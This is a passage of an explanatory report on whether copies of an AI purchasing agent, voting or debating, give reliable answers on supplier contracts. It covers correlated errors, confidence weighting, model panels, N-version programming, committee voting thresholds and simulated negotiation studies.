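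Self-consistent errors also limit what an owner can learn by adding copies. In the workshop's earlier mix of deals, q is 0.95 on 75% of them and 0.35 on the rest. Five copies answering a yes-or-no question would be unanimous on 61% of deals and right on 95% of those. Eleven copies, when unanimous, would be right 99.5% of the time. But if every copy always makes the same mistake on 5% of all deals, taken from the hard ones, going from five copies to eleven only raises the accuracy of a unanimous answer from 88.8% to 89.2%.

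Results were more encouraging for newer models on questions closer to business. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 800 finance questions, most of them from professional exams. They compared each answer with the answers to three altered versions of the question, which might be reworded, translated or padded with irrelevant text. Overall, 8.7% of answers were wrong, but the error rate was 5.8% for answers that stayed consistent across versions and 33.7% for the rest.

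Keeping only the consistent answers would therefore cut the error rate by about a third. But 60% of the mistakes were in the consistent group, and in 77.7% of those the model gave the same wrong answer to every version. The inputs differed, so this isn't quite the same as copies voting on one fixed file. Still, the gap between 5.8% and 33.7% suggests that an owner can learn more from a split than from agreement. Agreement lowers the risk of a mistake but doesn't remove it, and a split is a good reason to look at the contract.

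### Weighting votes by confidence

It seems sensible to give more weight to the votes of copies that are surer of their answers. Althoubi tried seven ways of doing this with all eight model settings on all five benchmarks. The weights came from signals such as the probability the model assigned to its answer, the length of the response and the number of hedging words like "maybe".

None of the 280 combinations beat plain voting by a statistically significant margin after a correction for the number of tests. Even without the correction, only five reached the usual 5% threshold, fewer than the 14 or so expected by chance. Weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time. When they differed, the weighted vote was right in 56.3% of cases, but the edge was too small and the differences too rare to matter.

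Bahuguna's measurements suggest one reason. Bahuguna compared the probability of the option letter Qwen2.5-7B wrote as its final answer with that of the next most likely option. Even when an answer disagreed with the most common one, the typical odds in its favour were at least 780 million to one. Across different questions, right answers had very high odds slightly more often than wrong ones. But among answers to the same question, the ones a vote must choose between, there was no detectable difference. The model's earlier text has probably determined the choice by the time it writes the letter.

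Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, also found that more probable responses to the same prompt were not reliably more correct. In their tests on Qwen3 models without reasoning, weighting votes by probability mostly reduced accuracy, which fits the result Wang and colleagues reported in 2022. However, Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 method by Taubenfeld and colleagues that weights each response by the model's own assessment of its confidence, and matches or beats plain voting with fewer samples. Althoubi also didn't test methods that discard low-confidence answers. For now, though, a workshop has little reason to use anything more complicated than a plain vote count.

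### Voting on one small step at a time

Voting can be very reliable when each vote covers a small, well-defined step. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues demonstrated this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Copies of GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model without extended reasoning, voted on each move and got all of them right.

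Each call to the model received a fixed strategy, the previous move and the current position of the puzzle's disks, and returned the next move and the new position. Several calls voted on each step, and the winning answer became the input for the next.

The number of votes was not fixed. Meyerson and colleagues kept sampling until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. Suppose a step has only one plausible wrong answer and each vote is right with probability q. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, and swap every right vote for a wrong one and vice versa. The swapped sequence ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The original has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is [q/(1 − q)]ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image. The same ratio holds for every such pair, so the right answer wins with probability

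qᵏ / [qᵏ + (1 − q)ᵏ].

If each copy of the buying agent has a q of 0.8 on clause 9, requiring a lead of three votes gives odds of 64 to 1 (4³) that the winning answer is right, or a probability of 98.5%, after an average of 4.8 votes. A fixed panel of five copies uses slightly more votes and is right only 94.2% of the time, because no votes are added when the result is close. But if q is 0.35, the same three-vote rule picks the right answer only 13.5% of the time, after an average of 7.3 votes.

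In the puzzle, q was very high. With one error per 1,000 votes, single votes would produce about 1,050 mistakes over the whole solution. Requiring a lead of two would cut that to about one, and a lead of three, which Meyerson and colleagues used, would cut it to about 0.001. Each extra vote of lead multiplies the odds of being right, so the lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

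Small steps are essential to this. If a model is right on 99% of moves and one answer covers 100 moves, only 37% of answers will be right throughout. Copies that make mistakes at different points will also give different answers, so it takes many more votes for one answer to build a lead. With one move per vote, the right answer is by far the most likely, a program can match answers exactly, and the vote removes a mistake before later steps build on it.

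Meyerson and colleagues also discarded any response that was very long or broke the required format, instead of trying to repair it. Such responses were more likely to be wrong, and discarding them reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. Even so, a few steps had much higher error rates than the rest for no apparent reason, and one of them needed 18 votes.

Negotiating a deal is much less orderly than solving this puzzle. Every prompt contained the strategy, so the experiment tested whether the model could follow a plan, not make one. The steps were also nearly all alike. But in a preliminary experiment on multiplication, the model also had to decide how to split up each problem. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit problem and 95% of the six-digit ones. Still, a vote doesn't prove that a step is correct. *On the Reliability of Networks of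 AI Agents* (2026), a theoretical paper, classes this kind of voting as random repetition rather than a check whose result is certain.

Stopping early can save money even where agreement is a weak sign of correctness. Ding simulated a rule that stopped collecting answers once a consensus had formed. The rule needed an average of 19.8 answers instead of 50 and made just as many mistakes.

### Which deal questions suit a vote

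Self-consistency suits a deal question only if the question has a definite answer, such as "What is the last delivery date that avoids a penalty?" when the contract is clear. "Is this a good supplier?" has no definite answer, so if all the copies say yes, their agreement may only reflect a shared preference that the owner doesn't have.

The copies' answers must also be comparable. "€1.92", "1.92 euros per unit" and "€7,680 for the order" all describe the same price for 4,000 hinges. A program that counts them separately could let a wrong answer win because more copies wrote it the same way. The workshop should therefore specify the unit, the currency and whether the price includes tax. But if the program groups answers too loosely, it will count answers that differ in an important detail as agreement.

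Finally, the model must usually be right on that kind of case, or at least more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. Breaking a question into smaller ones can help. The workshop could ask which steel index clause 9 uses, what share of the price follows it and whether there is a ceiling. An ordinary program can then calculate whether the clause could take the price above €1.80.

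Splitting the question won't help if the model doesn't know what a term means. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that gaps in knowledge produce the same mistake in every sample, whereas slips in reasoning vary. Their paper is a synthesis without new data, but the distinction is plausible. If it holds, voting would help more when copies sometimes overlook a sentence than when they all misunderstand a trade term.

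The owner can't judge this last condition from the votes alone. Zhang and colleagues recommend checking how often consistent answers are wrong on a small set of cases with known answers before relying on consistency in a new field. Suppose the copies agree on 60 old contracts and a lawyer finds they were right every time. The owner can then be 95% confident that when the copies agree on similar contracts, they are wrong less than about 5% of the time. One mistake among the 60 would raise that limit to nearly 8%.

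## Ways to make copies err differently, and how well they work

Extra votes can't correct a misreading that most copies share, so the owner can try varying the copies by changing how they sample, what they read or which model they run on. Researchers have tested this mainly with benchmark questions and programming tasks. The benchmarks include one on law but none on deals.

Suppose the workshop splits a yes-or-no vote equally between two versions of its delegate. As the number of votes grows, the vote on a given deal settles on the right answer if the two versions' average q is above one half, and on the wrong answer if it is below. The original version has a q of 0.35 on hard deals. If the second version has a q of 0.75 on those deals, the average is 0.55 and the vote comes out right. If the second has a q of only 0.5, the average is 0.425 and the vote still comes out wrong. A second version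 that reasons differently therefore corrects the vote only if it is right often enough on the deals that the original tends to get wrong.

### Temperature, wording and order

Raising the temperature is the smallest change. It makes the copies' answers vary more, but they all still come from one model with one set of instructions. If that model has learned the wrong meaning of a trade term, a higher temperature won't correct the error.

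Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, tried several temperatures in AIMO 3, a competition of 50 olympiad-level maths problems. Eight copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, attempted each problem, and a vote chose the answer. At a temperature of 1.0, the system solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs, with a standard deviation of 1.7. Single runs at 0.5, 0.8 and 1.2 solved 38, 40 and 37 problems, differences that chance could explain.

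Rewording the prompt can remove errors that a particular phrase causes, and legal readings can be sensitive to phrasing. It does little about other errors. In the finance questions described earlier, models often gave the same wrong answer to every reworded or translated version. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked five small open-weight models to judge which of two responses was better. One prompt style asked for a direct choice, and the other asked for a score for each response first. On the RewardBench data set, errors were just as correlated between judges with different prompt styles as between judges with the same style.

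Changing the order of the options addresses a narrower fault, a preference for a position on the list. Suppose a copy picks the right answer 70% of the time when it comes first and 40% of the time when it comes second. A large vote will probably be wrong if every copy sees the right answer second, but probably right if half the copies see each order, because the average accuracy is then 55%. Reordering takes almost no extra work, and the fault is common. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine models leaned towards the response labelled A on RewardBench, despite an instruction in the prompt not to. But reordering can't help a copy that misunderstands the options.

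The same study measured how much such changes reduce the errors different models share. The nine models were worth 2.18 independent votes with the standard prompt and between 2.15 and 2.18 with a reworded prompt, reversed labels or a higher temperature. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the figure to 1.94. The study applied each change to all nine models at once, so it doesn't show what happens when each copy gets a different prompt.

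### Assigned strategies and roles

Nitarach's main experiment gave the copies different prompts. The original prompt was to work step by step, with planning and checking. The other three were to try small cases and look for a pattern, to work backwards from the constraints, and to identify the type of problem and apply a standard technique. With five copies on the original prompt and one on each of the others, the system solved 40 problems. It also solved 40 with a split of three, two, two and one, and 38 with an equal split.

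Mixing strategies brought no noticeable gain. Nitarach concludes that more diversity makes the results worse, but the data don't support that, because most mixes had only one run and all three scores lie within one standard deviation of 39.3.

The most likely reason is that the other strategies were weaker. When all eight copies used the same alternative strategy, they solved 37, 39 or 36 problems, depending on the strategy. A fifth strategy, writing code first, solved 41 in its first run but only 38 and 34 when Nitarach repeated it. A weaker strategy may solve a few problems that the original prompt would miss, but it also lowers q on problems that the original prompt would have solved. The equal mix solved 36 problems to the original prompt's 38 even at a temperature of 0.5, where different strategies should help most because the copies vary less by chance.

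Nitarach also argues that the copies' errors were already uncorrelated, so diversity had nothing to improve, but the negative correlations in the study are not evidence either way. Nitarach estimates the correlation separately for each problem from the number of correct attempts, using a formula that always gives −1/(N − 1) for N attempts. With eight attempts, the result is −0.143 whether one of them is right or seven are.

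The choice of model mattered far more than the prompts. With the same eight attempts, the smaller gpt-oss-20b solved an average of 31.0 problems.

The workshop could tell one copy to read the contract as the supplier's lawyer and another to look for the highest possible price. Such roles may lead a copy to notice a sentence that the others skip. They can't supply missing knowledge, so telling a model to act as a steel trader won't teach it how steel indices work.

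### Different documents and tools

Documents can correct errors that come from missing information. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without internet access on 305 multiple-choice questions. Some of the hardest questions depended on a resolution that the prompt didn't include, or on a recent court ruling. All 15 models missed one question about the resolution and 14 missed another, so a vote among them could not have made up for the missing text.

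A vote is also a poor way to pool information. If one of five copies has the current steel index and the other four rely on memory, those four can outvote it. The owner should give the index to all five. Giving copies separate sources is useful when the sources ought to agree, such as two providers of steel prices, because a difference then points to a fault in one.

Tools have similar limits. A copy that can run code will make fewer arithmetic errors, but any fault in a shared tool affects every copy that uses it.

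### Debate between copies

In a debate, the copies answer, read one another's answers and reasoning, and then answer again. A copy that overlooked a sentence may notice it when another copy quotes it. But if all the copies misunderstand the sentence, debate gives them no new information, and it makes their votes less independent.

*Debate or Vote* (2025) models debate mathematically: each copy puts weights on the possible answers and adds to them as it sees what the others chose. An urn with three balls for the right answer and two for the wrong one behaves in much the same way. If you draw a ball at random and return it with another of the same kind, the share of right balls rises to 4/6 with probability 0.6 and falls to 3/6 with probability 0.4, so on average it stays at 0.6. Debate among identical copies can likewise move the group towards either answer on a given question, but on average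 it doesn't make them more accurate.

*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts this with a result by Hu and colleagues that debate can beat a majority vote. In their model, one response that strongly fits the right answer makes later responses more likely to be right. The disagreement seems to depend on whether copies recognise a good argument or only count opinions.

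Experiments suggest that agents that debate one another often follow the majority. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), agents that began in a correct majority ended up right more than 97% of the time, but a wrong majority discouraged agents from correcting themselves. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), three agents debated for twelve rounds. By the end, they were together worth only 1.02 to 1.07 independent votes, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for agents that reconsidered their answers alone. Debate improved little on the first vote, and it led all three agents to agree on a wrong answer more often.

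Some studies report gains. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) gave three copies of Llama 3 8B different expert roles and let them discuss each question before voting. The copies answered 58.5% of the StrategyQA reasoning questions correctly, compared with 55.5% for a single copy reasoning step by step. On a set of murder mysteries, the figures were 55.2% and 29.5%. However, the researchers didn't compare the debate with three votes cast without discussion. They also found that longer discussion slightly lowered accuracy, while accuracy rose by up to 3.3% when each copy began by drafting its own answer.

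Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, used two controls to separate the effect of debate from that of answering again. Some copies saw only their own previous answer, and others saw answers to unrelated questions. On difficult arithmetic problems, which Qwen2.5-7B initially got right about 10% of the time, debate raised accuracy by 16.4 percentage points and reconsidering alone raised it by 18.2. Most of the benefit apparently came from the second attempt, not from the other copies' arguments. Seeing unrelated answers left the copies' answers about as varied as reconsidering alone did.

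*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports a clearer disadvantage for debate. On a set of hard multiple-choice questions, the same model scored 60.7% when its copies debated and 66.7% when each copy corrected itself alone. Bertalanič and Fortuna found the two methods within five points on all three of their benchmarks, so the size of the loss is uncertain. Most of these models were small, and debate may work better with stronger ones. A workshop that tries debate should at least record every copy's vote before the discussion starts.

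### Panels of different models

The biggest change is to use different models, though the panel members are then, strictly speaking, no longer copies. This can remove errors specific to one model's training, but not errors that all the models learned from similar data.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested a panel of models from seven families. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of pairs, and the best single model on 71.8%. Errors were only slightly more correlated between models from the same family than between models from different families, and the most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different families. The test took the majority opinion of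 100 people as the correct answer, so some of the errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

Even on questions about Colombian law, which had documented legal answers, models that got the same question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected by chance. The 15-model vote scored 84.3%, lower than four individual models, the best of which scored 90.5%.

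On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. This is weak evidence for Manrique and colleagues' interpretation that the group "knows" the answers, because 15 independent random guessers would produce at least one right answer on 98.7% of four-option questions.

Newer and stronger models don't necessarily make less correlated errors. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.56 among GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses, so the three were worth 1.4 independent votes. Adding three Gemini models and five weaker open-weight models produced a panel of eleven worth 3.8 independent votes, but its majority vote was less accurate.

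| Panel and task | Average member | Best member | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models, sentence pairs | 67.5% | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| 15 models, Colombian law | 74.6% | 90.5% | 84.3% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok, response pairs | 92% | 93% | 93.3% |
| Eleven strong and weak models, same response pairs | 78% | 93% or more | 91.5% |

All four panels beat their average member, but none clearly beat its best. Much of the favourable evidence on panels uses the easier comparison, with the average member. A well-known 2024 study by Verga and colleagues found that panels of smaller models outperformed single large judges, but according to *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, it compared them with the average judge. A panel can even do worse than its average member. On a second set of 300 response pairs, the vote of GPT, Claude and Grok was right 68.0% of the time, while the three averaged 71%.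 The panel of eleven did best on that set, with 71.3%.

The relevant comparison depends on what the owner knows. If the workshop doesn't know which model reads contracts best, a panel protects it from picking a bad one. If it has old contracts with known answers, it can test the models on them and use the best one, though that model will probably do a little worse on new contracts than it did in the test.

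Mixing models works better than repeating one. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain possible if errors were independent. When all the programs came from one model, the share was below 30%. The choice of models mattered much more than the prompting strategy or the programming language.

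### A precedent from software engineering

Engineers faced the same problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, and the system uses the output that most of the programs produce. The method relies on the programs failing independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs without discussing the work. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Of the 27, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of a million random tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as expected if failures were independent, and eight failed together on two of those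 tests.

About half of the faults affected more than one program. Four programmers, for example, had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong in borderline cases when the computer works with limited precision. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people who work separately still make the same mistakes there. They did not blame the specification, which they had corrected after an earlier experiment. Copies of one delegate face the same hard parts and also share all their training.

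*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs that AI agents wrote in three programming languages, using many models. At least two programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Voting in groups of three still cut the average number of failures in a million tests, from 387 for single programs to 131. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of the single-program average, and 27 of the 48 never failed. Many of the others failed on the same 419 tests because they shared a mistake about circles, and any group of three that included two of those programs failed on those tests too.

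### Checks of another kind

Knight and Leveson noted that hardware designers, besides duplicating parts, work out how the parts could fail together and change the design to prevent it. The workshop can do something similar by asking which mistakes its copies are likely to share, then adding a check that doesn't depend on the same model.

With the earlier mix of easy and hard deals, one copy gets 160 of 200 deals right on average, and three copies voting get 163. Suppose that instead of adding copies, the owner adds a check that catches half of the single copy's 40 mistakes and wrongly flags 5% of its correct answers. A person then has to review 28 deals, 20 with real mistakes and 8 false alarms. If they resolve all of them correctly, the total rises to 180. These rates are invented, but even a mediocre check can help more than extra votes if it catches mistakes that the copies share.

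Of these checks, a calculator uses the least compute. If clause 9 ties 40% of the price to a steel index and the index rises by 25%, the price goes from €1.65 to €1.65 × 1.10 = €1.815, which is above the cap. A calculator will get this arithmetic right every time, but if the copy has read 40% as 4%, the resulting price will still be wrong.

Market price data can catch errors that copies share because they were trained on the same old data. For example, they may all treat €1.65 as a normal price when comparable hinges now cost €1.30. It can also reveal an unusually low quote, which may mean the supplier is offering the wrong hinge. But price data can't help the copies interpret a clause, and an outdated feed would mislead them all in the same way.

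A human reader is the most useful outside check on what a clause means. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, ten people's judgments were worth an estimated 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. But people share misconceptions too, as the radar programs showed, and a lawyer costs far more than another copy. The lawyer should read clause 9 before seeing the copies' answer, so that it doesn't influence the lawyer's reading.

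There is little direct evidence on how much such checks would add to a vote. In the mathematics competition, gpt-oss-120b found the right answer at least once in 20 attempts on about 45.5 of the 50 problems, roughly six more than voting solved on average. Nitarach suggests that a program able to recognise right answers could recover some of these, but did not test one. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer without new experiments, recommends human review and rule-based checks for similar reasons. Substituting a mathematical answer back into the problem is often an easy way to test it. For clause 9, a program can check the arithmetic, but someone still has to establish what the clause says.

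## Letting copies vote on whether to accept a deal

A vote to accept an offer commits the workshop's money. Signing a bad deal and missing a good one rarely cost the same, so the owner has to decide how many copies must agree before the workshop signs. Economic theory about committees can help the owner choose that number. The evidence on AI comes from simulated negotiations and benchmark tasks, and no one appears to have tested copies of a delegate voting on real deals.

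### Running the vote

A program first saves a fixed version of the offer, its supporting documents and the owner's instructions. Five copies then vote separately to accept or refuse the offer. The program treats an unreadable answer as a refusal and applies a rule the owner chose beforehand to the votes. A single separate process then signs or declines. Before signing, it checks that the offer is still open and still matches the saved version. If the supplier has changed anything, the copies vote again.

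Research on automated negotiation teams uses a similar arrangement. *Intra-Team Strategies for Teams Negotiating Against Competitor, Matchers, and Conceders* (Sanchez-Anguix, Aydoğan and colleagues, 2016) describes experiments in which three software agents form one side of a negotiation. The agents communicate only with a mediator program, which collects their votes and sends the team's replies to the opponent.

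The copies should have no power to sign. If each could sign, the workshop would accept an offer as soon as any one copy approved it. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) calls an organisation that works this way a polyarchy. A polyarchy accepts more projects, good and bad, than a committee of the same size that requires more than one approval. Repeating a failed vote until it passes has much the same effect.

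### How many copies must agree

In Sah and Stiglitz's model, every member of a committee of n judges each project, and the committee accepts it if at least k members approve. A higher k keeps out more bad projects but also more good ones. The best k depends on how much is at stake on each side, which a single ratio captures:

B = (share of bad projects × loss from each) / (share of good projects × gain from each).

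If B is 1, accepting everything breaks even. Leaving aside the cost of judging the projects, the committee's profit is proportional to

(share of good projects accepted) − B × (share of bad projects accepted).

Sah and Stiglitz show that the best k rises with B. They also prove that the best k is at least a majority when B is above 1 and each member is more likely to accept a bad project than to reject a good one. As members are added, k should rise, but by less than the number added.

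A committee whose members make mistakes independently could make perfect decisions if judging projects cost nothing. Running another copy costs almost nothing, but copies share errors. Suppose one copy of the buying agent accepts 20% of bad deals and 90% of good ones, and ρ, the correlation between copies' votes, is 0.5 among bad deals and among good ones. A beta-binomial model, in which the chance that a copy accepts varies across deals according to a beta distribution, gives the probability of each possible vote count.

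The first copy accepts a bad deal with probability 0.2. If it accepts, the deal is more likely to be a misleading one, so the second copy accepts with probability 0.6. If all the earlier copies have accepted, the third, fourth and fifth accept with probabilities 0.73, 0.8 and 0.84. All five therefore accept 5.9% of bad deals. If their votes were independent, the figure would be 0.2⁵, or 0.03%.

| Votes needed to accept | Bad deals accepted, ρ = 0.5 | Good deals accepted, ρ = 0.5 | Bad deals accepted, independent | Good deals accepted, independent |
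|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single copy | 20.0% | 90.0% | 20.0% | 90.0% |
| 1 of 5 | 38.7% | 97.6% | 67.2% | over 99.9% |
| 3 of 5 (majority) | 17.9% | 91.6% | 5.8% | 99.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 11.5% | 87.0% | 0.7% | 91.9% |
| 5 of 5 (unanimity) | 5.9% | 79.0% | 0.03% | 59.0% |

When copies make correlated errors, a majority vote is barely better than a single copy. Even with unlimited copies, a majority would accept 16.9% of bad deals. Requiring unanimity reduces acceptance of bad deals by more than two thirds. It also rejects fewer good deals than it would with independent copies, because copies that share errors also tend to be right together.

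Suppose that 60 of every 100 offers are good and earn the workshop €300 each, while the other 40 are bad and lose it €900 each, so B is 2. With ρ = 0.5, the workshop would earn about €9,000 per 100 offers if a single copy decided, €10,050 if a majority had to accept, €11,510 if four of five did and €12,090 if all five did. If the copies were independent, requiring four of five would earn the most, because unanimity would reject too many good deals.

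For these correlated copies, unanimity is the best of the five possible rules whenever B is above about 1.4, though above about 13 the workshop would do better to refuse every offer. If a bad deal lost only €200, B would be 0.44 and a simple majority would be best. The acceptance rates are invented, but an owner with enough old offers could estimate real ones.

A unanimity rule doesn't always need five runs, because the copies can vote one at a time and stop at the first refusal. This is similar to the hierarchy Sah and Stiglitz describe, in which each level judges only the projects that the level below has approved. In the example, voting this way takes an average of 1.5 runs for a bad deal and 4.4 for a good one. However, if a copy refuses, the owner doesn't learn how the remaining copies would have voted.

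### What a close vote means

The full tally can help the owner decide whether to trust the result. If independent voters are each right with probability p on a yes-or-no question, and both answers were equally likely beforehand, the formula for a fixed lead in the Towers of Hanoi experiment also gives the chance that a majority leading by m votes is right:

pᵐ / [pᵐ + (1 − p)ᵐ].

Sasahara and colleagues apply it to 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Before anyone sees the votes, the majority has a 93.8% chance of being right. If the vote is 8 to 6, a lead of two, the chance falls to 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or 84.5%.

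The formula doesn't include the total number of voters. As List (2004) points out in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, a vote of 507 to 493 is therefore stronger evidence than a vote of 12 to 0, because its lead is 14 instead of 12. List also shows that this stops being true if voters recognise one kind of case better than the other.

The workshop's copies do this, since they accept 90% of good deals and refuse 80% of bad ones. If their votes were independent, each vote to accept would multiply the odds that the deal is good by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, and each vote to refuse would divide them by 0.8/0.1, or 8. An 8–6 vote to accept would therefore cut the odds that the deal is good by about a third.

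Correlation makes a lead even less informative, because the formula assumes that p is known for the particular deal. An 8–6 split mainly shows that the model is close to undecided about the deal, and is weak evidence of which side is right. If copies are right 70% of the time on average and ρ is 0.5, the beta-binomial model gives an 8–6 majority only a 53% chance of being right. Even a 14–0 vote has only an 87% chance, compared with more than 99.99% for independent voters.

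The next table applies this to the workshop's five copies, again with 60% good offers. The last column assumes that the workshop signs only after a unanimous vote. It shows how much the owner would gain on average by checking an offer personally, assuming the owner always decides correctly and ignoring the time the check takes.

| Votes to accept | Chance the deal is good, independent | Chance the deal is good, ρ = 0.5 | Value of the owner's check, ρ = 0.5 |
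|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | over 99.9% | 95% | €43 |
| 4 | 99% | 68% | €205 |
| 3 | 68% | 52% | €156 |
| 2 | 6% | 38% | €114 |
| 1 | 0.2% | 24% | €72 |
| 0 | under 0.1% | 6% | €17 |

If a check takes €100 worth of the owner's time, the program should send the owner any offer that gets two, three or four votes to accept, which would be about 18 offers in every 100. If a bad deal lost €3,000 instead of €900, even offers that every copy voted to accept would be worth checking.

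Sasahara and colleagues advise keeping a minority answer visible if it identifies a potentially serious risk. If one copy notices that the supplier's bank details have changed since the last order, the owner should hear about it even if the other four voted to accept the deal.

Some experimental evidence supports letting a system decline to answer when too few copies agree. In *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles*, Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues (2025) ran 50 copies of Llama 3 70B on arithmetic problems and had the system report "no consensus" if too few copies agreed on an answer. Requiring more votes increased accuracy among the answers given from 61% to 88% on multiplication, and from 48% to 65% on longer expressions. It also left more questions unanswered, including some that the system would have answered correctly with a lower threshold.

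Even under strict rules, about one in eight multiplication answers and about one in three answers to the longer expressions were wrong. The model is old, though, and the copies in this test had to answer without showing their work.

### Prices and packages

The copies may also have to choose a number, such as the price in a counter-offer. Suppose they suggest €1.48, €1.52, €1.55, €1.58 and €15.50 per hinge, the last because of a misplaced decimal point. The average is €4.33, but the median, the middle value, is €1.55. One absurd answer can't move the median far. But if three of the five copies rely on the same outdated price list, the median will be outdated too.

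A majority vote would also choose the median if every copy prefers prices closer to its own suggestion. At least three of the five copies suggested €1.55 or less, and at least three suggested €1.55 or more, so no other price can beat €1.55 in a head-to-head vote.

When overpaying is worse than losing the deal, the owner can set the price limit below the median of the copies' answers. Suppose each copy names the highest price at which it would sign, and the answers are €1.68, €1.70, €1.74, €1.75 and €1.79. A majority would sign at up to €1.74, four of the five at up to €1.70, and all five at up to €1.68. The owner can therefore work out the result of any k-of-n rule from one set of answers. An ordinary program should still enforce the price cap of €1.80, whatever the copies answer.

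Deals with several terms are harder, because voting on each term separately can produce a package that makes no sense. Suppose three copies draft a counter-offer, and each thinks the supplier will accept only if the workshop concedes something:

| Copy | Price | Payment | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Low | After 60 days | Slow |
| B | Low | In advance | Fast |
| C | High | After 60 days | Fast |
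| Majority on each term | Low | After 60 days | Fast |

Each copy conceded one term, but the combined offer contains no concessions, so all three copies would expect the supplier to reject it. If each copy had conceded two of the three terms, the vote could have produced an offer that conceded all three.

A similar problem can arise when the copies decide whether to sign. Suppose a deal is acceptable only if both the price and the delivery date are acceptable. Copy A approves both, copy B approves only the price, and copy C approves only the date. Each term passes two to one, but two of the three copies would refuse the deal. Philosophers and legal scholars call this the discursive dilemma.

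Which vote to follow depends on what the copies disagree about. Voting on each term works fairly well if the terms are separate questions of fact and the owner has fixed the rule for combining them. Suppose a deal has two terms, and each of three copies judges each term correctly with probability 0.8, with all errors independent. Voting term by term accepts 80% of deals in which both terms are acceptable, compared with 70% for a vote on the whole deal. When exactly one term is unacceptable, voting term by term wrongly accepts 9% of deals, compared with 7% for a vote on the whole deal. If the copies are weighing one term against another, as in the counter-offer, they should vote on complete packages.

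Another option is to settle the terms in order, with each choice depending on the earlier ones. Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues tested a version of this with three agents that negotiated the price, cancellation fee, payment deadline and bar discount for a group booking with a hotel. All three agents wanted each term to move in the same direction, but they differed on which terms mattered most.

For each term, each agent asked for the value it needed given the terms already settled, and the mediator took the most demanding request. An agent stopped asking once the partial offer satisfied it. Any terms left over were set in the hotel's favour.

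Against an opponent that matched concessions, this method gave the team the highest average satisfaction, 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. A single representative who decided for the whole team scored 0.70, and two methods that voted on complete offers scored between 0.44 and 0.50.

Copies of one delegate would probably gain less from the term-by-term method, because they all serve the same principal and so have no separate interests to protect. The comparison with the representative is also imperfect, because the representative used a different bargaining strategy. Against an opponent that barely conceded, the representative reached no deal in ten attempts, although no other method scored above 0.19 against that opponent.

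### Mistakes and missing instructions

A vote can reduce the number of bad deals that result from plain mistakes, such as arithmetic errors, if the copies don't all make the same mistake. But some deals are bad because they go against a preference that the owner never stated, and a vote can't supply that preference.

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) measured how often language-model agents agree to deals that lose money. In 9,840 simulated negotiations, a buyer and a seller bargained over a quantity and a total payment. The seller's cost was 30 per unit and the buyer could resell at 60, but only the buyer knew whether demand was likely to be high or low. Both agents had the profit formulas and instructions to refuse any deal with a negative expected profit.

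In the main experiment, each of nine models negotiated with itself. At least one side accepted an expected loss in 19.2% of negotiations between the weakest models, 0.6% between mid-range ones and none between the strongest, such as GPT-5.2. Most of these failures came from GPT-4o-mini, which failed in 36.2% of its negotiations, and Qwen2.5-14B, which failed in 20.0%. They were the only two models that didn't reason at length before answering. When the strongest models from different companies negotiated with one another, 3 of 1,440 deals had an expected loss, all with Qwen3-Max as the seller.

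In 79% of the loss-making cases that Liang and Xu classified, the buyer paid more than its expected revenue. In the rest, the seller charged less than its costs. The buyer's calculation is harder because some units may go unsold. Suppose a buyer orders 80 units to sell at 60 each, and demand averages 80 with a standard deviation of 10. Selling all 80 would bring in 4,800, but the buyer can expect to sell only about 76, for about 4,560. If the buyer pays 4,700, the deal looks profitable but has an expected loss of about 140.

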